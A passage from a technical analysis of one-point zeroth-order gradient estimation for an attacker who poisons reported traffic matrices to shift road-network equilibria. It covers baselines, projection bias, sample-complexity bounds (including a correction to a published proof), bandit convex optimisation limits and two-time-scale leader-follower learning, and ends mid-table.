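With one parameter, every number in the estimate is easy to check. At a = 0 with r = 0.1, the two-road objective L(a) = 0.25a² − 0.125a − 0.375 gives

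L(0.1) = −0.385 and L(−0.1) = −0.36.

A negative a means that the attacker understates the delay on road 2. The one-point estimate is −3.85 in one case and +3.60 in the other. Their mean is −0.125, which is exactly the slope, but each estimate is around thirty times as large as the slope, and the positive one has the wrong sign. The standard deviation is 3.725. Averaging m independent draws divides it by √m, and the result is called the standard error. To reduce the standard error to 0.0125, a tenth of the slope, the attacker needs (3.725/0.0125)² trials, or about 89,000. At one equilibrium a day, estimating this one slope in a two-road network would take over 240 years.

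The noise comes from the level of L. Near a = 0 the objective is about −0.375, and a perturbation of 0.1 changes it by at most 0.015. Each draw is therefore a large term, −0.375/r with a random sign, plus a small term that contains the slope. In general, a draw has length n|L(θ + u)|/r, so a smaller radius increases the noise and a larger one increases the bias. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* calls this conflict a standoff. The two-road network allows a large radius because there is no bias below the kink. With r = 0.5, the draws are −0.75 and +0.50, and 2,500 trials would be enough. In other networks, the attacker would not know in advance how large r could safely be.

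A cheaper remedy is to subtract a fixed number b, called a baseline, from each outcome before multiplying:

(n/r²) (L(θ + u) − b) u.

This changes the mean by (n/r²) b E[u], which is zero because u and −u are equally likely. The argument works for any b chosen independently of the u it multiplies. Flaxman and colleagues introduce the one-point estimate by using the same argument in reverse. They start from the average of (L(θ + u) − L(θ))u, which looks like an ordinary difference, and note that the L(θ) term averages to zero.

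It does not drop out of the noise. Subtracting L(0) = −0.375 in the example turns the draws into −0.10 and −0.15. The mean is still −0.125, but the standard deviation falls to 0.025. The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

| Subtracted number | Possible draws | Standard deviation | Trials for a standard error of 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −3.85, +3.60 | 3.725 | about 89,000 |
| the previous trial's outcome | −0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 100 |
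| L(0) = −0.375 | −0.10, −0.15 | 0.025 | 4 |
| the mean perturbed outcome, −0.3725 | −0.125 | 0 | 1 |

To subtract L(0), the attacker needs one extra trial to observe it. The calculation is then a two-point estimate, based on the difference between two outcomes.

The mean perturbed outcome is the best baseline in general. Every u on the sphere has the same length, so the average squared length of a draw is (n²/r²) E[(L(θ + u) − b)²]. This is smallest when b is the average of L(θ + u), and because b doesn't affect the mean of the draws, the same b also minimizes their variance. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this that also covers estimates that reuse old trials. It connects the result to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method in which a learner varies its actions at random and shifts towards those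 whose reward exceeded a baseline. An attacker who perturbs reports and weights each perturbation by its outcome does the same with one action per episode.

An attacker doesn't know the average outcome, but can approximate it by averaging recent outcomes. Qiu and colleagues tested this by searching for small changes that make a handwritten-digit classifier misclassify an image. Replacing L(θ) with the average of the current batch of outcomes cut the number of steps needed by nearly half with one update rule and by half with another. The batch average includes the outcome it is subtracted from, which violates the condition on b and shrinks the estimate slightly. Dividing the sum by one less than the number of trials corrects the shrinkage exactly.

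Flaxman and colleagues suggest subtracting the previous period's outcome as a baseline, which requires no extra trials and helps if conditions and parameters change little from one period to the next. Ye and Chang (2025) show in *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* that with exact outcomes and a convex objective that has a finite L₀, the number of trials this method needs grows with n at the same rate as for the best two-point methods.

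Random variation in the outcomes limits all of these remedies. Suppose the total travel time in the two-road network varies by 1% from day to day for reasons unrelated to the attack. This adds noise of 0.0375 to each draw, so an attacker using L(0) as the baseline needs 13 trials instead of 4, even if the attacker knows L(0) exactly. Dividing by a smaller r would magnify this noise too. Ye and Chang find that the previous outcome helps little when such variation is large, because the difference between two noisy outcomes contains the noise of both.

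A baseline is useful even when the leader cannot model how the followers respond to its choice. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) studies decisions that change the distribution of the data they are evaluated on, much as reports change traffic. It also subtracts a constant, and shows that the variance falls when the constant is close to the current value of the objective. Pan and Zhu's algorithm subtracts nothing, so an attacker who used it as written would have extra variance from the level of the objective, which is about −γ near the honest report if the price of anarchy there is close to 1.

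### Staying inside the allowed set

The smoothing identity assumes that the attacker can observe L at θ + u for every u on the sphere. This is never true for the matrices F and D, because their column sums are fixed and a random change to a column almost surely changes its sum. The allowed matrices form a lower-dimensional set in the space of all matrices, so any ball around an allowed matrix includes matrices that aren't allowed. The set also has edges, where entries reach zero, and the honest report is at a corner.

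Pan and Zhu handle this by projection, so the attacker reports the allowed matrix nearest to F + u but still multiplies the outcome by u. Their proof that the estimate is accurate assumes the recorded outcome is L(θ + u), but this is false if projection has changed the report.

Projection biases the estimate in the two-road network if the attacker can only overstate the delay on road 2, so that a cannot be negative. At a = 0, the perturbation +0.1 gives a draw of −3.85, as before. The perturbation −0.1 is not allowed, so projection returns it to a = 0, where the outcome is −0.375 and the draw is +3.75. The mean is now −0.05 instead of −0.125. Reducing r doesn't remove the bias, because half the trials still land on the starting point and give no information about the slope. As r goes to zero, the mean approaches −0.0625, half the true slope.

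The identity still holds here, but the projected algorithm estimates the gradient of a different function, the blurred version of L(Proj(θ)). L(Proj(θ)) extends the objective beyond the limit by giving every forbidden point the value of its nearest allowed point. This extension is flat to the left of a = 0, and blurring averages the flat part with the sloping part. Projection has little effect away from the edges. If every entry of F is well above zero, projection only removes the part of u that changes the column sums, and to first order the estimate gives the gradient along the allowed directions.

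Halving a slope does not change its sign, so with one parameter the attacker still moves in the right direction. With several parameters, projection can change the direction of the estimate, because it weakens only the slopes of the parameters at their limits.

For large matrices, the effect near the honest report is much stronger than halving. Projecting a column means subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the column adds up to 1. For example, if the honest column (1, 0, 0) is perturbed by (0.02, 0.05, −0.03), the subtracted amount is 0.035 and the report becomes (0.985, 0.015, 0), so an intended shift of 0.05 shrinks to 0.015. In a column with 76 entries, many more perturbed entries are positive, so the subtracted amount is larger. A rough calculation for small normally distributed perturbations suggests that only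 about four of the 75 off-diagonal entries in each column stay above zero. In most directions, the estimate would then retain about a twentieth of the true slope, with no reduction in noise to compensate.

In their simulation, Pan and Zhu draw the perturbations from a standard normal distribution instead of a sphere. Normal perturbations are valid and lead to a similar identity, with a normally weighted average in place of the average over the ball. But a standard normal matrix with 5,776 entries has a length of about 76, while no two column-stochastic matrices of that size are more than about 12.3 apart. Unless the attacker scales the perturbations down, nearly every trial starts far outside the allowed set, and its outcome gives little information about the slope at the current point.

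*Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) describes fixes for both problems in games where each player learns only from its own payoff. To handle the sums, the attacker draws u only from directions that keep them fixed. For F, it can draw a random matrix, subtract each column's mean so that the changes in that column add up to zero, and rescale the result to length r. The dimension n in the formula must then be the number of free directions. With 76 roads, this is 76 × 75 = 5,700 instead of 5,776, since one entry in each column follows from the others.

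Trials near the edge of the allowed set could fall outside it. Flaxman and colleagues prevent this by restricting the learner to a slightly smaller copy of the set, shrunk towards an interior point, so that a ball of radius r around any point of the copy lies inside the original. Bravo and colleagues instead move each point a little towards an interior point before perturbing it. In the two-road example, if the smallest permitted value is a = 0 and r = 0.1, the attacker works from a = 0.1 upwards. At a = 0.1 the trials are at 0 and 0.2, and the mean estimate is −0.075, the exact slope there. The slope at a = 0, however, is −0.125. Because the estimate is for a slightly different point from the one the attacker wanted, Bravo and colleagues count two errors proportional to r, one from blurring and one from the shift. The variance grows like 1/r², so they balance it against these errors by reducing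 r over time in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of rounds.

The margin causes little loss if the best point lies well inside the set, as a = 0.25 does. If the best point lies on the edge, the attacker can never reach it exactly, and the resulting loss is at most L₀ times the remaining distance.

For column-stochastic matrices the margin adds substantial distortion, because the set is thin in every direction. Each column's 76 entries add up to 1, so at least one entry is no larger than 1/76. Even around the most central matrix, in which every entry is 1/76, the largest ball that fits has a radius of about 0.013. For a smoothing radius a tenth of that size, the attacker must stay at least a tenth of the way from the edge towards the centre. The nearest allowed substitute for the honest report then spreads a tenth of each road's traffic evenly over all 76 roads, which alone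 adds 0.375 to the distortion term. The small radius also increases the noise, and without a baseline a single draw has a length of about 4 million times |L|.

*Bandit Convex Optimisation* describes a method that avoids a fixed margin by replacing the ball with an ellipsoid fitted to the allowed set around the current point. The ellipsoid is long in directions where there is room and short in directions where a limit is near, so every trial is allowed. The estimate is noisier in the short directions, and the method offsets this by taking smaller steps near the edges. Its guarantees are for convex losses, but the attacker's objective may not be convex.

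## How many samples the one-point estimate needs

In Proposition 1, Pan and Zhu state how many trials the attacker must average to get a good gradient. For any small ε, they find a threshold for the smoothing radius r and one for the number of samples m, both polynomials in 1/ε and, for m, also in n. If r is small enough and m large enough, the average

ĝ = (1/m) Σ (n/r²) L(θ + uᵢ) uᵢ

lies within ε of the true gradient ∇L(θ) with probability at least 1 − (n/ε)^(−n). The statement covers the matrices F and D separately, each with its own number of entries as n.

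A polynomial sample count rules out exponential growth, but the powers matter a lot when n is in the thousands. Pan and Zhu only sketch the proof, and the sample count in their sketch is too small. A complete proof is short and gives the correct powers.

### A proof with explicit constants

Suppose that the constant L₁ is valid everywhere within r of θ, that |L| is at most Lmax there, and that the attacker observes L exactly at each θ + uᵢ, without projection. A finite Lmax exists because both the distortion and the total latency have upper limits. The error then has two parts:

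‖ĝ − ∇L‖ ≤ ‖∇L_r − ∇L‖ + ‖ĝ − ∇L_r‖.

The blurring bias ‖∇L_r − ∇L‖ is at most L₁r, as before, so setting r = ε/(2L₁) keeps it within ε/2, half of the permitted error. The sampling error ‖ĝ − ∇L_r‖ must then be at most ε/2.

Since uᵢ has length r, each draw has length at most

B = (n/r²) · Lmax · r = nLmax/r.

The draws are independent and have mean ∇L_r. Each draw's deviation from this mean averages to zero, has length at most 2B, and has mean squared length at most B². When the attacker averages m draws, the deviations partly cancel, leaving an error with mean squared length at most B²/m. The typical sampling error is therefore at most B/√m, and 4B²/ε² trials are enough to reduce it to ε/2.

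That is only the typical error. To keep the probability of a larger one below p, an argument from the mean square alone (Chebyshev's inequality) needs 4B²/(pε²) trials, which is four million times B²/ε² if p is one in a million. The vector Bernstein inequality replaces 1/p with a logarithm by also using the fact that no draw can be longer than B. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants. Take independent random vectors with mean zero, lengths of at most M, and mean squared lengths that add up to V. For every t > 0, the length of their sum is at most

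2√(Vt) + 2Mt

except with probability at most 2e^(−t). Here M = 2B and V is at most mB². Choosing t = log(2/p), with the natural logarithm, and dividing by m gives

‖ĝ − ∇L_r‖ ≤ 2B√(t/m) + 4Bt/m.

If m = 64B²t/ε², the term with the square root equals ε/4. The other term equals ε²/(16B), which is at most ε/4 as long as ε ≤ 4B. (If ε is larger than 4B, the sampling error is below ε/2 for any m, since it can never exceed 2B.) The total error is then at most ε, which proves the proposition. Inserting B, and then r = ε/(2L₁), gives

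m = 64 (nLmax/(rε))² log(2/p) = 256 n² L₁² Lmax² log(2/p) / ε⁴.

Estimating one gradient therefore takes n²/ε⁴ trials, up to constants and logarithms. Averaging the noise down to ε contributes a factor of 1/ε². The radius contributes another 1/ε² because it has to shrink with ε, which makes every draw longer. For p = one in a million, the factor in front of B²/ε² is now about 930 instead of four million.

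The dimension n enters the inequality only through the length of the draws. A similar inequality in *Statistical Estimation of the Poincaré constant and Application to Sampling Multimodal Distributions* (2019) would reduce the constant 64 to about 8 when ε is much smaller than B.

In the two-road network, L₁ = 0.5. For ε = 0.05 the rule gives r = 0.05, and for p = 1% the formula gives about 7.9 million trials at a = 0, though roughly 150,000 would be enough. The bound is conservative partly because it sets aside half of the allowed error for bias, which is zero in this network.

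The one-point estimate needs far more samples for a whole road network. Pan and Zhu's formula for L₁ is 1 plus a positive multiple of γ, so r can be at most ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the 5,776 entries of F, and an attacker near the honest report with γ = 1, |L| is about 1. A single draw then has a length of about 115,000, and reducing the typical sampling error to 0.05 takes more than five trillion equilibria. In their simulation, Pan and Zhu use a sample size that scales only with √76.

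### The price of near-certainty

The proof allows any failure probability p, but Pan and Zhu state the result for p = (n/ε)^(−n). This makes log(1/p) equal to n log(n/ε), so the number of samples grows as (n³/ε⁴) log(n/ε) rather than n²/ε⁴, as it would for a fixed p.

For F and ε = 0.1, the stated failure probability is about one in 10^27,500. The factor log(2/p) is then about 63,000, compared with 5.3 for a failure probability of 1%, so the attacker would need 12,000 times as many trials. The attack does not need such certainty. If the attacker makes two estimates per round for 1,000 rounds and accepts a 1% chance that any of them fails, each estimate can have a failure probability of 0.01/2,000, which makes log(2/p) 12.9.

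### A missing square

In their proof sketch, Pan and Zhu split the error as above and also use the vector Bernstein inequality. But they print a sample count proportional to

n · (nL²/(rε)) · log(n/ε).

With their failure probability, the derivation above gives

n · (nLmax/(rε))² · log(n/ε).

In the printed count the square applies only to L. It should apply to the whole fraction.

The sketch closely resembles the proof of a lemma by Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, a system's state changes linearly from step to step, a controller applies inputs that depend linearly on the state, and the aim is to minimise a total cost that is quadratic in states and inputs. Fazel and colleagues treat the matrix that defines the controller as θ and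 estimate the gradient of the cost from the costs of simulated runs, using the same one-point formula. Their lemma has the same failure probability, and their sample count squares the whole fraction. The exponent is easy to misread because it is inside the brackets, directly after the fraction.

The printed count is too small even in the two-road network. With ε = r = 0.05 and a proportionality constant of 1, it gives 169 trials. The draws at a = 0 have a standard deviation of 7.5, so the standard error is 0.58, more than ten times the permitted error, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about two times in five. A larger constant would help only until ε became small enough, because the count grows too slowly as ε shrinks. Halving ε also halves r, which doubles the length of the draws. Apart from the logarithm, the printed count grows by a factor of four, which is only just enough to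 offset the longer draws. In the example, halving ε to 0.025 raises the count to 830 trials but lowers the standard error only to 0.52.

Pan and Zhu's printed count is therefore too small by a factor of n/(rε), which is more than a million for the F matrix with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05. Proposition 1 is still true, because it only requires a polynomial count, and n³/ε⁴ with a logarithm qualifies. Two smaller slips are harmless. The proposition requires r to be at most a polynomial in 1/ε, but the proof uses the reciprocal of that polynomial. The sketch also gives 2nL/r as the largest length of a draw. Fazel and colleagues can use such a bound because their cost is positive, but near the honest report the attacker's L is about −γ, which would make the largest length negative. Replacing L with Lmax fixes this.

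A baseline would bring the count down to roughly the printed order. If the attacker subtracts L(θ) from every outcome, the difference is at most L₀r, so no draw is longer than nL₀, however small r is. The same proof then gives

m = 64 (nL₀/ε)² log(2/p),

which grows like n²/ε². Even this overstates the cost for small r. The difference L(θ + u) − L(θ) is approximately the gradient's component along u times r, and its mean square is ‖∇L‖²r²/n. The mean squared length of a draw is then about n‖∇L‖² instead of n²L₀², so the leading term of the count grows like n/ε². But the saving depends on exact outcomes.

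### Choosing the radius when outcomes are noisy

Suppose again that travel times vary at random from day to day, and the attacker observes L(θ + u) + ξ, where the noise ξ is independent of u and has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each draw then contains an extra term (n/r²)ξu, which has length n|ξ|/r. This term doesn't change the mean of the estimate, but it adds (nσ/r)² to the variance. The inequality from the 2019 paper still applies if the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, because it limits the average size of large deviations and doesn't require a maximum.

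Without a baseline, this noise adds little to the estimate's variance. If σ is 1% of |L|, the level of L contributes 10,000 times as much variance as the noise. A perfect baseline removes the level's contribution and leaves only the noise, so it cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of about 10,000.

Noise also limits how small r can be. The table below compares values of r in the earlier two-road example, where the attacker subtracts L(0), the outcomes vary by 1% (σ = 0.00375) and the target standard error is 0.0125.

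| Radius r | Standard deviation from the curve | Standard deviation from noise | Trials, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.375 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.075 | 37 |
| 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0075 | 100 |

The best radius is near 0.12, where the two sources of variation are equal. Blurring again adds no bias here.

In general, the attacker has to balance bias against variance. Let s² be σ² plus the mean squared difference between the outcome and the baseline, and treat s as fixed. The mean squared error of the average is at most

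L₁²r² + n²s²/(r²m).

It is smallest when the two terms are equal. Setting the total to ε² then gives

r = ε/(√2 L₁) and m = 4 L₁² n² s²/ε⁴.

The radius is close to the one in Pan and Zhu's proof. Even with a perfect baseline, the number of samples again grows like n²/ε⁴, because the noise does not shrink with r and the baseline cannot reduce it any further.

If L has three derivatives, the bias is at most cr² for some constant c, as in Spall's analysis, so r can be of order √ε. The count then falls to about n²/ε³, although c may depend on n.

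Another remedy is to make the noise cancel. Malik, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization*, study linear control with pairs of runs that share the same random starting state. Subtracting one run's cost from the other's removes most of the variation caused by the starting state. They stress that two separate measurements would not achieve this, because their noise would differ. A simulator can replay the same random conditions, but an attacker on real roads cannot replay the same traffic with a different report.

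### From one gradient to a stationary point

An accurate gradient is good for one step. To find a point where the gradient is small, the attacker has to repeat the estimation in every round. Ignore the constraints on the matrices, and suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true gradient. With step size 1/L₁, the definition of L₁ implies that one step lowers L by at least

(‖∇L(θ)‖² − ‖ĝ − ∇L(θ)‖²) / (2L₁).

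As long as the true gradient is longer than 2ε, this is at least 3ε²/(2L₁). L can fall by no more than Δ, the difference between its starting value and its minimum. After at most T = 2L₁Δ/(3ε²) rounds, the attacker must therefore have reached a point where the gradient is no longer than 2ε. Multiplying by the cost of each gradient gives a total of order

n² L₁³ Lmax² Δ log(2/p) / ε⁶.

The attacker needs this many trials for F and the same number again for D. Doubling the accuracy of one gradient estimate takes 16 times as many trials, and doubling the accuracy of the stationary point takes 64 times as many. Proposition 1 covers only the gradient estimate, not the stationary point.

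Linear control is much cheaper because its cost function has a helpful property called gradient domination. For some constant λ,

C(θ) − C* ≤ λ‖∇C(θ)‖²,

where C is the cost and C* its minimum. A point with a small gradient then has a nearly optimal cost, even though C isn't convex, so descent cannot stop at a poor local minimum. The number of rounds needed to bring the cost within ε of the best grows only like log(1/ε). Fazel and colleagues used this to prove that gradient descent finds the best controller from simulated costs alone.

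Fazel and colleagues did not work out the powers in their total sample count. Malik and colleagues read the analysis as giving about 1/ε⁴, which matches the number of samples needed to estimate a gradient with error ε. But because of gradient domination, a gradient error of order √ε is small enough to bring the cost within ε of the best, and replacing ε with √ε in 1/ε⁴ gives 1/ε². Malik and colleagues prove this rate for the algorithm of Fazel and colleagues and for a method that takes a small step after every draw. With pairs of runs that share randomness, about 1/ε samples are enough.

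Later work improved the one-point rate as well. *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) reaches about 1/ε without pairs by changing the step size over time. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) reaches the same rate for two faster variants of gradient descent.

Large batches don't improve the convergence rate over single draws. Malik and colleagues simulated batches of 1, 50 and 500 draws, and the larger batches often needed more runs in total. A more accurate gradient estimate allows a longer step, but only up to the length at which the controlled system becomes unstable. Batches do have a more reliable guarantee, because Malik and colleagues prove that the single-draw method succeeds with probability ¾, while for batches they can make the failure probability very small with little extra sampling.

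None of these faster rates is available to the attacker, because gradient domination fails for the attack objective. Gradient domination would make every point with zero gradient a global minimum, but on the two identical roads with γ > ½, the gradient is zero at the honest report, which is the worst available choice.

### What is known for convex objectives

Research on bandit convex optimisation gives much sharper limits for learners who see one outcome per round. The usual measure is regret after T rounds. The loss function is convex but may change between rounds.

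In their original paper, Flaxman and colleagues proved that the regret of gradient descent with one-point estimates grows at most like T^(3/4) if the losses have a finite L₀. The exponent comes from the same trade-off between bias and variance. If |L| is at most Lmax and R is the radius of the allowed set, the noise in the estimates adds about RnLmax√T/r to the regret. The blurring, together with playing at perturbed points, adds about 3L₀rT. The two terms are equal when r is proportional to T^(−1/4), and their sum then grows like T^(3/4). Without a finite L₀, the bound is T^(5/6), because a bounded convex function can be very steep near the edge of its domain, so the learner has to stay further from the edge, which increases the regret. Zinkevich had already proved that the regret grows like √T when the learner has the full gradient in every round.

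For a fixed convex objective, a regret bound also limits the number of trials needed to find a good point, because the objective's value at the average of the points tried is at most the average of their values. On a ball, the regret bound of Flaxman and colleagues is of order √n · T^(3/4), so the learner gets within ε of the best value after about n²/ε⁴ trials. The non-convex attacker needs trials of the same order to estimate a single gradient.

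Reaching √T regret with one outcome per round took about a decade. Bubeck and co-authors showed in 2015 that it is possible for one parameter, and Bubeck and Eldan extended this to any number of parameters in 2016, but neither result came with an algorithm. Algorithms followed, and the open question since then has been how the regret depends on n. In November 2026, Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues lowered the best upper bound from n^(5/2)√T to n^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms, in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*. (Their title uses d for the dimension and n for the number of rounds.) Bubeck and co-authors had conjectured this rate in 2017.

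Their method gets more out of each outcome than a gradient. It draws the perturbation u from a normal distribution. If each entry of u has variance v, the matrix

L(θ + u)(uuᵀ − vI)/v²

is on average the Hessian of the blurred objective. With one parameter and the two-road formula L = 0.25a² − 0.125a − 0.375 extended to all values of a, the average is exactly 0.5, the true second derivative. The learner uses these noisy estimates of curvature to narrow the perturbations in directions where the loss curves steeply. It also restarts whenever it can verify that it has done better than every point in the region it is searching.

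Bounds on only the size of the bias and the variance, like those used earlier in this section, could not have given this rate. According to Bakhtiari and colleagues, Hu and co-authors showed in 2016 that such bounds alone cannot establish √T regret, even for smooth convex losses.

In *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (July 2026), Rajaraman and Han proved that no method can do better than n^(4/3)√T in the worst case once T is at least of order n^(10/3). Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, developed the proof under their guidance. The previous lower bound, n√T, came from linear losses. The best upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of n^(1/6), which is about 4 for the 5,776 entries of F.

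The loss functions in the proof combine two parts, and the larger one dominates the outcome. One part is a bowl whose bottom is at the unknown best point. The other is small only inside a narrow tube, and a hidden matrix determines where the tube lies. Outside the tube, the learner can infer almost nothing about the bowl from outcomes, so it needs many trials to find the tube before it can learn where the best point is.

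For T between n² and n^(10/3), Rajaraman and Han prove a lower bound on regret of √n · T^(3/4), which the method of Flaxman and colleagues attains. With n = 5,776, this range runs from about 33 million to 3.5 trillion rounds, leaving constants aside. Over that range, the simplest one-point method is therefore as good as any, at least for the worst convex function. Rajaraman and Han also prove that getting within ε of the best value takes at least on the order of n^(5/2)/ε² trials when ε is below n^(−1/4), and n²/ε⁴ for larger ε.

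### Why the convex bounds do not carry over

All the upper bounds rely on convexity. If L is convex and θ* is its best point, then

L(θ) − L(θ*) ≤ ∇L(θ) · (θ − θ*),

so the slope at the current point limits how much better any other point can be, however far away it is. The attack objective gives no such assurance.

The two-road network shows how this goes wrong. Let γ be three times S_opt, about 2.16, and let a be negative as well as positive. A negative a affects drivers in the same way as a false delay on road 1. For a between −1.5 and 0.5,

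L(a) = −a² − 0.75a − 2.25.

At the honest report the slope is −0.75, so the attacker increases a and stops at a = 0.5, where road 2 is empty, the total latency is 1 and L = −2.875. But the minimum is L = −3.375, at a = −1.5, where all the drivers are on road 2 and the total latency is 1.5. Even with the exact gradient in every round, the attacker ends up 0.5 above the minimum, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

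Finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function takes far more samples. A function with a known L₀ can be flat except for one dip of depth ε, which may be only ε/L₀ wide in every direction. The number of places where the dip could be grows exponentially with n, and a sample outside the dip doesn't show where it is. Methods for non-convex problems therefore usually look for a stationary point instead.

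The lower bounds do not establish how many trials the attacker needs either. Rajaraman and Han measure the distance from the best value, so their result does not limit how fast an attacker can find a stationary point. They also assume noise with standard deviation 1 for losses that change by at most 2 across the allowed set. Exact outcomes would be far more informative, since n + 1 of them are enough to approximate every slope by differences. The hard functions in their proof may not correspond to any road network. Travel times that rise smoothly with traffic restrict the possible shapes of L, and a method that uses these restrictions could need fewer trials than the worst case for convex functions.

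## Updating leader and followers on two time scales

The trial counts so far assume that drivers have settled before the attacker reads the total. Researchers use two designs to handle this settling time, and often call both "two time scales".

### Waiting for the followers or moving with them

In the nested design, the leader fixes θ, lets the followers adjust until they have more or less settled, observes the outcome, and then changes θ. Pan and Zhu's algorithm is nested, although they call it two-time-scale, because every trial ends with the drivers at the poisoned equilibrium and the algorithm has no rule for how they get there. They leave attacks on traffic that is still settling to future work. If settling takes K follower steps, their T rounds of 2m trials take 2mTK steps, and the earlier counts left out the factor K. In a simulation, K is the number of iterations of the equilibrium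 solver, such as the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly shifts some traffic to the currently fastest routes.

In the single-loop design, the leader and followers each take one small step at every iteration, so the leader does not wait for the followers to converge. The followers' step size β is larger than the leader's step size η, and the ratio η/β goes to zero over time. The leader therefore changes slowly enough that the followers have nearly settled each time it updates.

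*A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for preferring a single loop. The right number of follower steps per leader step is hard to choose, and in some games both sides have to move at the same time. But the paper also points out that cutting a nested method down to one follower step per round leaves its guarantee with an error that never shrinks. The step sizes therefore have to let the follower keep up with the leader, since the leader no longer waits for it.

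### Why the followers stay close

The usual conditions on the step sizes go back to an analysis by Borkar in 1997. With k counting the steps, they are

Σ ηₖ = ∞, Σ βₖ = ∞, Σ (ηₖ² + βₖ²) < ∞, and ηₖ/βₖ → 0.

The infinite sums ensure that neither side's steps shrink so quickly that it stops before reaching its goal. The finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die out. For example, ηₖ = 1/k and βₖ = k^(−2/3) meet all four conditions.

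A short calculation shows what the ratio does. Let e be the distance between the current traffic and the equilibrium for the current θ, and suppose that each follower step removes a fraction β of it. Suppose also that the equilibrium shifts by at most A for each unit of change in θ, and that the leader's gradient is never longer than G. One leader step then moves the equilibrium by at most AηG, so after the next follower step the distance is at most

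(1 − β)(e + AηG).

Repeating this many times brings e down to at most AGη/β, however far away the traffic started, so the bound on the lag is proportional to the ratio of the step sizes. In the two-road network, A is ½ because one unit of false delay moves half a unit of traffic. If the attacker raises the false delay by 0.01 at every step and the drivers close half of the remaining gap each time, the share of drivers on road 1 stays 0.005 behind its equilibrium. If they close only a tenth of the gap, it stays 0.045 behind.

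This suggests using a large β, but random variation in the followers' choices limits how large it can be. If each step adds noise of size βσ, the noise remaining in the traffic has a mean square of about βσ²/2. The total squared error is then of order (η/β)² + β, and the two terms balance when η is proportional to β^(3/2). Hong and colleagues require this relation in their theorem for strongly convex reduced objectives, which are bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature everywhere. When η falls like 1/k, both β and the squared error fall like k^(−2/3).

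They also prove rates for other objectives. Here N is the total number of steps:

| Reduced objective | Leader step η | Follower step β | What the error measures | Error after N steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly convex | 1/k | k^(−2/3) | squared distance to the best point | N^(−2/3) |
| convex | N^(−3/4) | N^(−1/2) | excess over the best value | N^(−1/4) |
| not convex | N^(−3/5) | N^(−2/5) | squared length of the gradient | N^(−2/5) |

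In the last two rows, the step sizes are constant and depend on an N chosen in advance. The non-convex rate comes from three errors, each of order N^(−2/5) with the step sizes in the table. The leader can travel only a distance of order ηN, which contributes 1/(ηN). The followers' lag contributes (η/β)², and their noise contributes β.

To bring the gradient's norm below ε, the single loop therefore needs about 1/ε⁵ samples each from the leader's and the followers' problems. According to Hong and colleagues, an earlier nested method needs only 1/ε⁴ leader samples but 1/ε⁶ follower samples. On a road network the follower steps take up the calendar time, so on these figures the single loop would finish sooner. Each rate is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a sharper analysis can improve it.

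None of these rates applies directly to the attacker. The followers in this theory have no constraints, whereas traffic on a road cannot fall below zero. More importantly, the leader in this theory receives noisy derivatives, including second derivatives of the followers' objective, and uses them to compute the part of its gradient that comes from the followers' response.

In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a slow leader network, which estimates how valuable each action is, together with a fast follower network, which turns raw observations into features for the leader. Both learning rates decay, and the ratio of the leader's rate to the follower's goes to zero, as in Borkar's conditions. The leader uses only the direct part of its gradient, because working out how the follower's optimum depends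 on the leader would take too much computation.

Time-scale separation keeps the followers near their equilibrium, but it cannot replace the missing part of the gradient because it doesn't show the leader how that equilibrium would shift. An attacker who used only the direct part would still return to the honest report, as in the first two-road example. Leaving the other part out is harmless when the follower minimises the leader's own loss, since small changes in the follower don't affect that loss at the follower's optimum. Martinez and colleagues tried such a follower, but one that minimised the variance of the prediction errors performed better.

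### Lag when the leader sees only outcomes

An attacker who sees only totals has to estimate the part of the gradient that runs through the drivers from changes in those totals. When the drivers lag, the totals contain an error that, like random noise, is multiplied by n/r in the gradient estimate. Suppose that in the two-road network the attacker knows L(0) exactly and subtracts it, but the drivers' share on road 1 is 0.01 away from where it should be from the start of a trial until the attacker reads the total. The recorded L is then wrong by about 0.0025. This changes the estimate by 0.025 when r = 0.1, which is a fifth of the true slope of −0.125 in size, and by 0.25 when r = 0.01, which is twice the slope.

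Starting both trials from the same traffic removes most of this error, because the difference between the two outcomes cancels whatever they have in common. But it leaves another error. Let the drivers start from the equilibrium at a = 0 and close half of the remaining gap at each step. When the attacker introduces a false delay a, the share on road 1 after K steps is

x₁ = 0.75 + (a/2)(1 − 0.5^K).

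The drivers have made only the fraction 1 − 0.5^K of their eventual move. The trials at a = +r and a = −r both fall short by this fraction, and the average estimate is

−0.125(1 − 0.5^K).

Neither more trials nor a smaller radius changes this average. The probe causes the lag, so the lag is proportional to the radius r, and dividing by r cancels that factor.

At a = 0 the direct part of the gradient is zero, so lag only makes the slope look flatter. At other values of a, lag moves the point where the attacker stops. The direct part responds immediately but the part through the drivers is too small, so the attacker behaves exactly as if its weight γ were multiplied by 1 − 0.5^K. The last column of the table assumes that the drivers have settled at the current a before each pair of trials.

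| Follower steps per trial, K | Estimated gradient at a = 0 | False delay at which the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0625 | 0.083 |
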